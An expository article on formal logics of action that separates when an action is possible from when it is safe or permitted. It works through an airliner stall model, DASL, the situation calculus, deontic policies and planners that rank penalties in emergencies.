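# Safety preconditions of actions: formal reasoning about what a system can do and what it can safely do

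## States, actions and the conditions for acting

A precondition of an action is the condition under which an agent can carry it out, and a safety precondition is the condition under which the agent can do so safely. Safety preconditions are usually stricter, so some actions are executable but unsafe. Logicians, planning researchers and engineers study both conditions with logics of action, which are formal languages for describing when an action is possible and what it changes.

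Pulling an airliner's nose up hard can be possible but unsafe. On fly-by-wire aircraft, computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces normally limit the pull so that the wing keeps its lift. After certain faults, such as a disagreement between airspeed indicators, the aircraft switches to a mode called Alternate Law 2, which lacks some of that protection. The pilot can still pull the nose up, but the same pull can now stall the aircraft, meaning that the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and no longer holds the aircraft up. Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, developed a logic for this distinction between possible and safe actions, with the loss of Air France 447 as its test case. The logic gives each action a formula pre(a) for the conditions under which it can occur, and a more restrictive formula pre_s(a)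 for the conditions under which it is safe. The distinction also applies to software pilots. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a simulated cockpit for testing language-model agents, rejects malformed commands but executes valid ones that break its safety constraints.

### A model with four states

A transition system consists of a set of states, a record of which facts hold in each state, and a set of labelled arrows between states. An arrow from w to v with the label a means that doing a in w can lead to v. In *Multi-valued Action Languages with Constraints in CLP(FD)*, Dovier, Formisano and Pontelli (2009) write the system as ⟨S, ν, R⟩, where S is the set of states, ν gives every fluent (a fact that can change) a value in every state, and R is a set of triples (state, action, next state).

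Four states are enough to model the airliner, because the stick is either neutral or back and stall protection is either on or off. Each arrow is labelled *pull*, *release* or *fault*, where *fault* is the event that switches protection off.

| State | Stick | Protection | Aircraft | *pull* leads to | *release* leads to | *fault* leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | neutral | on | flying level | w3 | none | w2 |
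| w2 | neutral | off | flying level | w4 | none | none |
| w3 | back | on | flying, nose high | none | w1 | w4 |
| w4 | back | off | stalled | none | w2 | none |

This is crude (in a real stall the aircraft loses height, and letting go of the stick may not end the stall), but it is enough to separate the two conditions. A *pull* arrow leaves each of w1 and w2, but none leaves w3 or w4, where the stick is already back. So pre(pull) is "the stick is neutral". It includes no condition about stalling, although the *pull* arrow from w2 leads to a stall.

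In this model, each action has at most one outcome from any state. Other models allow more than one, as in the three-world example in Varzinczak's *On Action Theory Change* (2014), where an action taken in one world can lead to either of two worlds.

### Three notations for a precondition

The oldest of the notations still in wide use is the situation calculus, which John McCarthy devised in the 1960s as a way of describing change in ordinary first-order logic. A situation is a history of actions. S0 is the start, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. The expression Poss(a, s) means that a is possible in s. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, use a robot as their example:

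Poss(repair(r, x), s) ≡ HasGlue(r, s) ∧ Broken(x, s)

Robot r can repair x in situation s exactly when r has glue and x is broken. For the airliner, the corresponding axiom is Poss(pull, s) ≡ Neutral(s).

The preconditions of single actions determine whether a whole sequence can be executed. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, derives the rule that do(a, s) is executable if and only if s is executable and Poss(a, s) holds. Starting from w1, the sequence *pull*, *pull* fails this test at the second action, while *fault*, *pull* passes it at every step but ends in a stall.

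Planning languages attach a list of conditions to each action instead. Dovier and colleagues write this as executable(a, [conditions]). In their example, an old puzzle about sharing wine among three barrels, one can pour from barrel X into barrel Y if X holds some wine and Y is not full. If an action has several lists, only one needs to be satisfied. A program then works out the arrows from the lists and from separate statements of what each action causes. Satisfying a list is necessary for executing an action but not always sufficient, because the action's stated effects may contradict each other. Dovier and colleagues give the case of an action with an empty list, which therefore counts as always executable, but whose stated effects are that f becomes true and that f becomes false. No state fits that description, so the action has no arrows.

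Dynamic logic, the third notation, puts the action inside the formula. The formula [a]φ is true at a state when every a-arrow from that state leads to a state where φ is true. The formula ⟨a⟩φ, short for ¬[a]¬φ, is true when at least one a-arrow leads to such a state. Since ⊤ stands for a formula that is true everywhere, ⟨a⟩⊤ is true exactly when at least one a-arrow leaves the state. Herzig and Varzinczak, in *Metatheory of actions*, read ⟨a⟩⊤ as "the execution of action a is possible". In the airliner model, ⟨pull⟩⊤ is true at w1 and w2 and false at w3 and w4.

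The formula [pull]¬stalled is true at w1 and false at w2, as it should be. It is also true at w3 and w4, but only because no *pull* arrow leaves them, so none leads to a stall. A guarantee about every outcome of an action is therefore of little use until one has checked that the action has an outcome. Logicians use this same property to express that an action a is impossible. If ⊥ is a formula that is false everywhere, then [a]⊥ holds only where no a-arrow exists.

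Ahrenbach's logic belongs to this third family, but it starts with the formula pre(a) and allows a transition only from a state where pre(a) holds. In such a logic, pre(a) and ⟨a⟩⊤ are true in the same states.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Soutchanski's lecture first treats preconditions as necessary conditions only. If a robot can move block x to the table, then nothing is on top of x and x is not already on the table. From this one can infer that certain moves are impossible, but never that a move is possible, since some other requirement might fail. The converse implication gives a sufficient condition, and the two together form the biconditional that the situation calculus normally uses. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque define preconditions in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* as the "necessary and sufficient conditions" for an action to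 be physically possible.

Herzig and Varzinczak object to this practice. The biconditional φ ↔ ⟨a⟩⊤ is equivalent to ¬φ ↔ [a]⊥, and it merges two kinds of law that they think a modeller should keep apart. An inexecutability law, such as ¬hasGun → [shoot]⊥, means that nobody can shoot without a gun. An executability law, such as hasGun → ⟨shoot⟩⊤, means that anyone with a gun can shoot. Some earlier authors wrote down only inexecutability laws and left the reasoning system to infer when actions were available. Herzig and Varzinczak find this strange, though they grant that the matter is open to debate. A designer may want to guarantee that a robot never gets stuck, and a plan to load a gun and then fire it is useless without a guarantee that both steps will be available.

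Laws that look harmless separately can together imply something the modeller did not intend. *Metatheory of actions* gives the example of a law that nobody can tease a dead turkey and a law that one can always tease the turkey. Together they entail that the turkey is never dead. A simple consistency check misses the error because the theory does have models, in all of which the turkey is alive. The paper therefore requires that any such fact about the world follow from the laws about the world alone.

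The biconditional gives a definite answer for every action in every state, with one axiom per action, so a long sequence can be checked mechanically. But the answer is definite only because the biconditional assumes that the list of conditions is complete. For safety work, keeping the laws separate seems better to me because evidence that a dangerous command is unavailable is different from evidence that it is available. Proving the first takes an inexecutability law, and proving the second takes an executability law.

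### The qualification problem

No list of preconditions for a real action is complete. McCarthy named this the qualification problem and illustrates it in *Circumscription* with a rowboat. Rowing across a river requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements". The standard example since then has been a car. Lecture slides from York University give fuel and a charged battery as necessary but not sufficient for starting it, because a thief may have taken the engine or someone may have put a potato in the tailpipe.

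Checking an action's preconditions more carefully does not help much. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, asks how a driver who has checked the tailpipe can be sure that it stays clear during the walk to the front door. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) describes fully stating an action's preconditions as impractical and sometimes impossible.

McCarthy's remedy was to assume that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply that something does. In practice, the modeller adds a catch-all condition that nothing is abnormal, and the reasoning system assumes as few abnormalities as the facts allow. This method can give the wrong prediction when one action creates an obstacle to another. Suppose a robot glues a block to a table and then tries to lift it. We would expect the gluing to work and the lifting to fail, which involves one abnormality, an immovable block. But minimizing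 abnormalities also allows the gluing to fail for no known reason and the lifting to work, since this involves no more abnormalities. Thielscher rules out this second outcome by taking causes into account. The glue explains why the block will not move, but nothing explains why the gluing should fail, so the system assumes that the gluing works.

Such defaults suit planning, where a wrong guess often means only another attempt. They are riskier in safety work, and the risk depends on which formula is incomplete. If a modeller leaves a condition out of pre(a), the model will list as available some actions that would fail, and an engineer who searches it for dangerous actions will get false alarms. If a condition is missing from pre_s(a), the model will classify dangerous states as safe.

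Thielscher also separates strong qualifications, which make an action impossible, from weak ones, under which the agent can perform the action but the usual effects do not follow. A robot whose gripper is stuck cannot move the block, while a robot that drops the block halfway has moved it, but not to where it should go. The unprotected pull at w2 looks like a weak qualification, since a pull usually leaves the aircraft nose-high but still flying. However, an action can be unsafe even when it has exactly its usual effect, such as shutting down an aircraft's only working engine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes standard accounts of failed action as too coarse even for everyday cases, because they do not separate actions one cannot attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, from actions one can attempt but should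 expect to go wrong, such as withdrawing money from an account that lacks the funds.

### Executable and performed

⟨pull⟩⊤ is true at w1 whether or not the pilot ever touches the stick. It means that the action is available, and on an ordinary flight a hard pull is available for hours while nobody makes one. To write that an agent actually carries out a, one needs a further expression, does(a). The two stand in a one-way relation:

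does(a) → ⟨a⟩⊤

Nobody performs an action that is not executable. The converse would have every pilot performing every available action at once.

In the situation calculus, do(a, s) names the situation that would result from doing a in s, although it looks like a report that someone did a. Brachman and Levesque list "only hypotheticals" among the limitations of the basic language, because it cannot express that an action has occurred or will occur. Plain dynamic logic has the same limitation. This matters for Ahrenbach, who wants to infer a pilot's beliefs about the aircraft from the pilot's inputs. A copilot can infer something about the other pilot's beliefs from seeing a hard pull, but not from knowing only that a hard pull was available.

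### Knowledge and belief

Reasoning about what the pilot knows and believes requires two more operators. Kφ means that the agent knows φ, and Bφ means that the agent believes φ. Both are defined using possible worlds, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book. The worlds can be the same states as before, with new arrows between them. An action arrow leads to a state that may come next, whereas a knowledge arrow leads to a state that, for all the agent knows, may be the present one. Kφ is true at a world when φ is true at every world its knowledge arrows lead to, and Bφ is defined the same way with belief arrows.

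Suppose a pilot in w1 or w2 is watching only the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the nose is up or down. It shows level flight in both worlds, so knowledge arrows run from each world to itself and to the other. Let *on* stand for "stall protection is on". K(on) is false at both worlds, because the pilot cannot rule out w2, where protection is off. Now suppose the pilot takes protection for granted, as one might after years of flights on which it never failed. The belief arrows from both worlds then lead only to w1, so B(on) is true at both. The belief is correct at w1 but wrong at w2, where a pull that the pilot expects to end in w3 will end in w4.

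Four axioms do most of the work in logics of knowledge and belief, and each corresponds to a pattern in the arrows.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Pattern of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Kφ → φ | Whatever the agent knows is true | Every world has an arrow to itself |
| D | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | The agent does not believe both φ and its negation | Every world has an arrow to some world |
| 4 | Kφ → KKφ | An agent who knows φ knows that it knows φ | If arrows run from u to v and from v to x, one runs from u to x |
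| 5 | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | An agent who does not know φ knows that it does not | If arrows run from u to v and from u to x, one runs from v to x |

Axioms 4 (positive introspection) and 5 (negative introspection) have versions for belief, with B in place of K. *Epistemic logics* (Herzig, 2017) gives S5, with axioms T, 4 and 5, as the usual system for knowledge, and KD45, with axioms D, 4 and 5, as the usual system for belief. Belief lacks T because people can believe false things, as the pilot does at w2.

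Ahrenbach keeps KD45 for belief but uses only T for knowledge, arguing that earlier logics assume too much about human agents. Suppose the cockpit in the example now has a display that shows whether protection is on, and the pilot reads it at w1. The pilot can now rule out w2, so the knowledge arrow from w1 to w2 disappears and K(on) is true at w1. Then a fault takes the aircraft to w2. The display changes, but the pilot is busy and does not look again, so at w2 the pilot still cannot rule out w1. K(on) is false at w2 because protection is off. K¬K(on) is also false there, because the pilot cannot rule out w1, where K(on) is true. The pilot has lost a piece of knowledge without noticing, which axiom 5 for knowledge would make impossible.

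## The safety precondition, told apart from possibility and permission

At w2, where stall protection is off, ⟨pull⟩⊤ is true and a pull ends in a stall. The formula [pull]stalled describes that outcome, but it does not classify it as unacceptable or give a general way to write "this action is safe here". Ahrenbach's Dynamic Agent Safety Logic (DASL) provides one. It has a second function from actions to formulas, pre_s, and a second operator for carrying out an action safely.

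### Two preconditions and two operators

A formula of DASL is either an atomic fact p or a combination of simpler formulas:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | K_i φ | B_i φ | [i,(A,a)]φ | [i,(A,a),S]φ

Here i is an agent and a is an action. The formula [i,(A,a)]φ means that φ holds after i executes a, and the version with S means that φ holds after i executes a safely. S is a fixed mark, not a variable. A is an action structure, which lists the actions that might be taking place and what each agent thinks is happening. In Ahrenbach's example, one person reads the name of an Oscar winner from a slip of paper while another watches. The reader knows the name, but the watcher knows only that the reader has read some nominee's name, so for the watcher each possible reading is a separate action that may have occurred. When everyone can see which action occurs, the structure makes no difference, and the formulas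 can be shortened to [a]φ and [a,S]φ.

For the airliner, pre(pull) is "the stick is neutral" and pre_s(pull) is "the stick is neutral and protection is on". Ahrenbach's own safety precondition for a hard nose-up command requires the flight computers to be in their normal mode and the airspeed readings to agree on a cruising speed. DASL does not restrict how a modeller chooses pre_s. Setting pre_s(pull) equal to pre(pull) would give a consistent theory in which pulling into a stall counts as safe, so calculating pre_s from an action's effects lies outside the logic.

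An action can change both the facts and what the agents know, so DASL treats it as a step from one whole model to another. The function update(M, A, w, a, i) takes a model M, an action structure A, the actual world w, the action a and the agent i, and returns a new model with a new actual world. It builds them as follows:

1. The new worlds are pairs (v, b), where v is an old world, b is an action in A, and pre(b) is true at v.
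2. A knowledge arrow runs from (v, b) to (u, c) if one ran from v to u and, for all the agent knows when b occurs, the action might be c. Belief arrows follow the same pattern.
3. The new actual world is (w, a).
4. A function called post fixes which atomic facts hold afterwards.

If pre(a) is false at w, there is no pair (w, a), and update has no value. Ahrenbach's definition of post is circular, because it refers to the model that update returns, and that model depends on post. To avoid this, a modeller has to state each action's effects separately, as is done with arrows in the airliner model.

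Suppose again that the pilot is at w1 and cannot rule out w2, and the copilot truthfully calls out that protection is on. A truthful announcement has its own truth as its precondition, and this one is true only at w1. The new model therefore contains (w1, callout) but no successor of w2, and the pilot now knows that protection is on. If the pilot pulls instead, both worlds have a successor, because the stick is neutral in both. The aircraft is in fact nose-high and flying, but the pilot cannot rule out a stall until they check the instruments. Update removes worlds where pre fails but keeps those where only pre_s fails, so an agent who carries out an action learns that it was possible, but does not learn from this that it was safe.

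Two relations between models complete the semantics:

(M, w) ⟦a⟧ (M′, w′) iff pre(a) is true at w and update(M, A, w, a, i) = (M′, w′)

(M, w) ⟦a,S⟧ (M′, w′) iff pre_s(a) is true at w and update(M, A, w, a, i) = (M′, w′)

The formula [a]φ is true at w when φ is true at every (M′, w′) that ⟦a⟧ relates to (M, w). The truth condition for [a,S]φ is the same, with ⟦a,S⟧ in place of ⟦a⟧. Both relations use the same update function, so adding S restricts only the states from which an action may start and does not change its outcome. In everyday English, by contrast, "driving safely" describes a manner of driving. In DASL a gentler manoeuvre has to be a different action, and Ahrenbach's list of pilot inputs has separate entries for a nose-up command and a hard nose-up command.

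### Axiom SP

The axiom that connects the two operators is SP:

[a]φ ⇒ [a,S]φ

If φ holds after every execution of a, it holds after every safe execution of a. Suppose [a]φ is true at w, and let (M′, w′) be any result of executing a safely from (M, w). Update returns (M′, w′) by the definition of ⟦a,S⟧, and it has a value only where pre(a) holds, so pre(a) is true at w. Then ⟦a⟧ also relates (M, w) to (M′, w′), so φ is true at w′. So ⟦a,S⟧ is a subset of ⟦a⟧, which is one of the conditions in Ahrenbach's soundness theorem.

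This argument does not assume that pre_s(a) implies pre(a). Ahrenbach describes pre_s as the more restrictive function, but a careless modeller might define pre_s(pull) as only "protection is on". That is true at w3, where the stick is already back and nobody can pull it. SP still holds, because update has no value at w3, but it would be wrong to read pre_s(pull) alone as "a safe pull is available" there. The formula ⟨a,S⟩⊤ does express that a is safely available, because it is true exactly where pre(a) and pre_s(a) both hold.

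The converse of SP fails. No safe pull exists at w2, so [pull,S]¬stalled is true there for lack of any outcome, while [pull]¬stalled is false. For the same reason [pull,S]stalled is also true at w2. As with the plain operator, one has to check separately that an outcome exists. The form of SP that is easiest to use is therefore ⟨a,S⟩⊤ ⇒ ⟨a⟩⊤: whatever an agent can do safely, the agent can do. (DASL's other axiom about safe action, PR, concerns what the agent believes about the action's safety.)

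### Impossible, unsafe but executable, safe

Together the two preconditions divide the actions at any state into three groups. To have an example of each group at w2, we can add an action *hold* to the airliner model. This action leaves the stick where it is and leads from every state back to itself. Its safety precondition is that the aircraft is not stalled.

| Region | Preconditions | Formula | Example at w2 |
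|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | pre(a) false | ¬⟨a⟩⊤ | *release*: the stick is already neutral |
| Unsafe but executable | pre(a) true, pre_s(a) false | ⟨a⟩⊤ ∧ ¬⟨a,S⟩⊤ | *pull*: the aircraft stalls |
| Safe | pre(a) true, pre_s(a) true | ⟨a,S⟩⊤ | *hold*: the aircraft flies on level |

Whether an action is safe, unsafe or impossible depends on the state. *Pull* is safe at w1, unsafe at w2 and impossible at w3. If a fault at w1 makes *pull* unsafe there, ⟨pull⟩⊤ stays true, so a pilot who tests only whether the stick will move gets the same result before and after the fault.

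Engineers can prevent a pull on the stick from being both possible and unsafe in two ways. They can restore the protection, which makes the pull safe, or fit a lock that stops the stick from moving while protection is off, which makes the pull impossible. The lock would also stop a pilot who might need to pull the stick to clear a mountain.

### Permission in AOPL

Rules and regulations divide actions up in another way. Ahrenbach glosses pre_s as giving the conditions under which an action is "safely permissible", and the phrase invites confusion, because an authority can permit a dangerous action and forbid a harmless one. Keeping permission apart from safety takes a language for policies. One that fits models of this kind is the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Gelfond and Lobo designed in 2008. Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization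 and Obligation Policies*, lists its basic rules:

permitted(e) if cond

¬permitted(e) if cond

obl(h) if cond

¬obl(h) if cond

Here e is a single action, cond is a condition on the state, and h is either e or ¬e, where ¬e means refraining from e. So obl(¬e) means that the agent must not do e, and ¬obl(h) means that h is not obligatory. A policy accompanies a transition system and assigns each state a set of permissions and obligations. Software computes these permissions and obligations using answer set programming (ASP), a style of logic programming in which a solver finds the sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that a collection of rules supports.

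The word "normally" turns a rule into a default, which can have exceptions. A strict rule overrides any default that conflicts with it, and the statement prefer(d2, d1) lets default d2 override default d1. Gelfond and Lobo's own example concerns military officers:

d1: normally ¬permitted(assume_comm(C, M)) if authorized(C, M)

d2: normally permitted(assume_comm(C, M)) if colonel(C)

prefer(d2, d1)

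Officers may not command missions they authorized, but colonels may. If both rules were strict, they would contradict each other whenever a colonel had authorized a mission, and the logic program encoding them would have no answer set. If both were defaults with no preference between them, it would have two answer sets, one permitting the colonel to command the mission and one forbidding it. Inclezan wrote a program that detects such contradictions and ambiguities and shows the policy's author which sentences cause them. It also detects conflicts between permissions and duties. If officers must command a mission whenever a superior orders it, a captain who authorized a mission and is then ordered to command it has a duty to do something forbidden.

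Given a policy, an action e in a state is

- strongly compliant if permitted(e) follows from the policy,
- weakly compliant if ¬permitted(e) does not follow,
- non-compliant if ¬permitted(e) does follow.

An action that no rule covers is weakly but not strongly compliant. This matters for safety because most policies do not cover most dangers. With obligations, an agent either complies or does not. It complies if it does every e for which obl(e) follows and omits every e for which obl(¬e) follows.

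The definitions differ when an agent does several things at once. Inclezan calls a set of simultaneous actions non-compliant if the policy prohibits every one of them, whereas Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, require only that it prohibit at least one. If a car signals, which is permitted, while driving through a red light, which is not, the combination is non-compliant under Meyer and Inclezan's definition, but under Inclezan's it is neither strongly compliant, weakly compliant nor non-compliant. A safety check needs the stricter definition, because one dangerous action is enough to cause an accident.

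Questions of compliance arise only for actions the agent could carry out. Inclezan evaluates only physically possible states paired with actions that are physically executable in them. *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (2019) also separates possible from impossible actions, using a logic in which only an impossible action is both permitted and forbidden.

### Permitted but unsafe, forbidden but safe

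Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, test their software partly on a robot that finds its way through nine rooms, some of them locked, burning or contaminated. Two of the robot's rules show how much permission and safety can differ.

The robot must normally stay out of a burning room, but it may enter one if it has special protective equipment. With the ban phrased as a lack of permission, the rules become:

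d1: normally ¬permitted(enter(r)) if fire(r)

d2: normally permitted(enter(r)) if fire(r), has_equipment

prefer(d2, d1)

Suppose the robot stands at the open door of a burning room. Its protective suit withstands 300 °C, but the fire is at 600 °C. Then pre(enter) is true, since the door is open and the robot is next to it. Both defaults apply, d2 overrides d1, and permitted(enter) follows, so entering is strongly compliant. But a sensible pre_s(enter) requires that the room is not burning or that the suit can withstand the fire. Neither is true, so entering is unsafe even though it is executable and permitted.

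The policy was applied correctly here, but its author assumed that having the equipment meant being protected, and in this state it doesn't. The author could add the suit's heat rating to d2, and then the condition of its seals, but there would always be more conditions to add. This is McCarthy's rowboat problem, which affects permissions as much as preconditions.

The other rule forbids the robot to use its badge more than three times. Suppose it has used the badge three times and now stands at a locked door with an empty, cool room behind it. The precondition of opening the door with the badge is true because the robot has the badge and is at the door. The safety precondition is also true because nothing behind the door is dangerous. But ¬permitted follows from the policy, so the action is executable and safe but forbidden. The limit may have a good purpose, such as keeping a master badge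 from replacing ordinary keys, but that purpose need not be safety. A monitor that tested only for compliance would block this safe action and still let the robot walk into the fire.

A simulated mining robot in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) illustrates the problem with treating both kinds of rule alike. The robot moves on a grid of nine locations with low, medium or high risk and has to collect gold, silver and iron in that order. A human controller chooses one of three modes. In Safe mode the robot moves only to low-risk locations, in Normal mode it also accepts medium risk, and in Risky mode it ignores both the risk levels and the prescribed order. In the worked scenario, the three plans take 14, 12 and 7 steps, respectively. Glaze and Inclezan write the risk limits and the ordering rule both as obligations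 to refrain, and Risky mode drops them together. No mode suits a controller who is in a hurry and wants to protect the robot but doesn't care about the order of the ores. If the risk limits were in pre_s and the order in the policy, the controller could waive the order alone.

### Forbidden because it leads to a violation

Deontic logic, the study of obligation, permission and prohibition, is much older than AOPL. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, describe its classical form as largely static. Dynamic deontic logic brings in change by defining prohibition through the results of actions. It adds an atomic fact V, true in states where somebody has violated a norm, and defines an action as forbidden if it leads to such a state:

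forbidden(a) ↔ [a]V

An action is then permitted if it is not forbidden. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) traces the idea of a violation fact to Anderson, whose reduction of deontic notions later authors carried over to dynamic logic. If V holds only in the airliner's stalled state, w4, then *pull* is forbidden at w2 and permitted at w1.

"Leads to a violation" is ambiguous when an action has several possible outcomes. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* sets out two readings, on which an action is forbidden if every execution leads to a violation or if at least one does, and objects that both yield implausible theorems. Suppose that in gusty air a pull may or may not stall the aircraft. On the first reading, the pull is permitted because some executions avoid the stall. Every impossible action is also forbidden, since [a]V is true wherever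 a has no outcome. On the second reading, the pull is forbidden, as a safety engineer would want, but so is any action with even a remote chance of going wrong, and every impossible action is permitted. The two readings are certain to agree only where an action has exactly one outcome, as every executable action does in the airliner model.

A similar choice arises for permission. Van der Meyden's *The Dynamic Logic of Permission* distinguishes permission as lack of prohibition from "free choice permission". A pilot who hears "you may climb or turn" will assume that either manoeuvre is allowed. But if an action is forbidden only when every execution leads to a violation, "climb or turn" counts as permitted even if only one of the two avoids a violation, and the pilot might choose the other.

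Other logicians define permission independently of outcomes. *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies* (2014) uses a logic that interprets the deontic predicates independently of the operators that describe what actions lead to. DASL treats safety in much the same way, with pre_s as a separate part of the model. This separation is why DASL allows an absurd pre_s. It also lets a modeller mark an action as unsafe based on a flight manual's warning, without modelling the physics behind it.

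A single fact V cannot distinguish one violation from another. Mellema and Dignum recount that later logicians numbered violations by the norm concerned, so that an agent whose every option violates some norm could still look for the least bad one. Numbering was not enough for norms that people can break repeatedly, such as a duty to pay rent. Mellema and Dignum therefore use an operator that records the agent, the norm and the time of each violation. The violation of one norm can then activate another. In their example, dropping litter on a plaza violates one norm and activates a second, which gives the person a few time steps to pick the litter up before a fine is due.

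### Folding safety into the precondition

A modeller could avoid most of this machinery by replacing pre(a) with pre(a) ∧ pre_s(a) and treating every unsafe action as impossible. In the airliner model, the *pull* arrow from w2 would disappear.

Under this proposal, a planner would never choose an unsafe action, because it considers only actions whose preconditions hold. Existing planning software would work without changes and would have fewer arrows to search. No urgent goal or badly chosen setting could bring the unsafe action back, because the model would not contain it. This makes the proposal attractive for a robot whose every movement comes from the planner, provided that pre_s is right.

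But the folded model cannot represent a violation. Suppose a pilot does pull at w2. Then does(pull) implies that ⟨pull⟩⊤ is true, but the folded model makes it false. A monitoring program built on that model would have to infer that the pilot had not pulled or that the aircraft was not in w2, when it should raise an alarm. No one could use the model to work out what to do after a violation either, as Mellema and Dignum do with the litter. Accident investigators and designers of cockpit warnings need a model in which dangerous actions are possible.

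Folding also hides why an action is unavailable. The formula ¬⟨open⟩⊤ would be true of a door to which the robot has no key and of a door with a fire behind it, although the first calls for a key and the second for a fire extinguisher. Merhout and Inclezan built a scheduler for hospital nurses that keeps a record of violations, and in it understaffing a shift is strictly prohibited but not impossible. The penalty for a violation is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so a night shift with one nurse when it needs three gets a penalty of 7. To explain a decision, the program works out what would have happened otherwise and names the undesirable result that the actual schedule avoids. If understaffed schedules were impossible, there would be no such result to name. Labelling the parts of a folded precondition "physical" or "safety" would reveal which part had failed, but it would also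 reintroduce pre_s under another name.

The most serious problem arises when every available action is unsafe. A robot might be in a corridor with fire behind it, a contaminated room ahead and smoke building up where it stands. In the folded model no action is executable, including waiting, so the planner returns no plan. The robot will still do something, even if it only stands still, but the planner will not have compared that with the alternatives. Meyer and Inclezan raise this objection to an earlier design for goal-driven agents. That design let users either leave policies out or encode forbidden actions as impossible, and in the second case the agents would obey blindly "even if this may be detrimental".

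Their own architecture has degrees of compliance. The controller can ask the agent to reach a goal by a plan that is at least strongly or at least weakly compliant, and can allow a lower level if no plan meets the higher one. To go below the required level, the agent must perform a special bookkeeping action alongside the physical one, so each exception appears explicitly in the plan.

A modeller can keep pre and pre_s separate and still have the advantage of folding by instructing the planner to use only actions for which ⟨a,S⟩⊤ is true. The planner will find the same plans as in the folded model. If it finds none, it can report which safety preconditions prevented a plan, and the choice can then be made by a person or a ranking. Only folding makes the restriction impossible to lift, which may be useful for a few actions that no emergency could justify. Folding has no such merit in a model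 of human pilots, because it describes them as unable to do things that they can do.

### Ranking violations in an emergency

Tummala and Inclezan provide such a ranking. They extend AOPL with statements of the form penalty(r, p) if cond, meaning that an agent who breaks rule r incurs p points if cond holds. In their traffic example, a self-driving car incurs 1 point for exceeding a low speed limit by less than 10 mph, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph and 3 points for 20 mph or more. It also incurs 3 points for entering a "Do not enter" street. If one action breaks two rules, the car incurs both penalties. An earlier framework by Harders and Inclezan had a Risky mode that ignored policies and looked for the plan with the fewest steps.

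A controller declares whether the situation is an emergency. Outside emergencies, the planner minimizes total penalties and uses travel time to break ties. In an emergency, it minimizes travel time and uses penalties to break ties. On one journey in the worked example, the vehicle following the ordinary plan waits for a stopped school bus, breaks no rules and takes 67 time units. Under the emergency plan, it takes 30 time units and incurs 15 penalty points for entering a forbidden street and speeding on all four stretches of road.

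Because this ordering always puts time first, an emergency plan that saves a single time unit is preferred however many ordinary penalties it adds. Tummala and Inclezan mention a more moderate option, in which the controller sets a maximum time and the planner looks for the lowest penalty within it. That seems a better model for an ambulance whose patient must arrive within the hour.

Tummala and Inclezan do not allow trade-offs on rules that protect people. Failing to stop for pedestrians or for a school bus carries a penalty of, say, 50 points, and a separate constraint excludes every plan that incurs a penalty of that size, even in an emergency. In effect, the planner again treats the worst violations as impossible. This brings back the earlier problem that no plan remains if every option harms someone. For such cases, they suggest replacing the constraint with an instruction to minimize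 harmful actions before anything else.

Tummala and Inclezan compared their software with the earlier framework on 14 scenarios with the rooms robot and 13 with the car. In the rooms, both frameworks found plans of the same length, but the new one took less than half a second per plan and the old one took between two and four seconds. Emergency plans were sometimes much shorter than ordinary ones. In one scenario, the emergency route took 3 steps and the compliant route took 10. On the road, the new framework was slower, taking 3.6 to 18.6 seconds against 0.6 to 1.8 for the old one, largely because it also has to choose a good speed for each stretch. It also spent time evaluating rules about actions the car could not perform at the time, such as stopping at a place where it was not. Once they restricted the rules to executable actions, the slowest run took 6.0 seconds.

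In six of the 13 traffic scenarios, the new emergency plans were longer than the old Risky ones because the car now stopped for pedestrians or school buses. This is a clear improvement, but the rules still allow unsafe plans. Any speed above 55 mph counts as equally fast, and any excess of 20 mph or more over the limit receives the same 3-point penalty. On a road with a 25 mph limit, 65 mph and 85 mph therefore score the same. In one scenario, people are crossing at the next junction, and the emergency plan has the car approach them at 85 mph on such a road and then stop. The plan obeys the pedestrian rule, and it is possible in the model because stopping is a single action with no braking distance. A safety precondition for driving towards that junction would have to include the distance the car needs to stop.

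## Deriving a safety precondition from what an action leads to

DASL takes pre_s as given. For a whole aircraft, Ahrenbach recommends going through a flight safety manual and writing down the conditions for every pilot action. In Ahrenbach's computer-checked version of the logic, each action has two instrument configurations, one for pre and one for pre_s, and the modeller enters both by hand. But a modeller who has already described what each action does, and who can specify the outcome to avoid, can calculate pre_s instead.

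### The weakest precondition

*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) shows how to derive a computer program's precondition from its required result. For a program S and a required result R, the weakest precondition wp(S, R) is true in exactly those states from which S is certain to finish with R true. It is called the weakest because every other condition that guarantees this holds in only some of those states.

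For an action a and a required condition φ, the definition becomes

wp(a, φ) = ⟨a⟩⊤ ∧ [a]φ

The action must have an outcome, and φ must hold in every outcome. In the airliner model, no pull is possible at w3 or w4, and a pull at w2 ends in a stall. Only w1 meets both requirements, so wp(pull, ¬stalled) is equivalent to "the stick is neutral and protection is on". A careful modeller would write the same pre_s(pull) by hand, but here it follows from the arrows. A condition derived this way also implies pre(a), which DASL does not require of pre_s.

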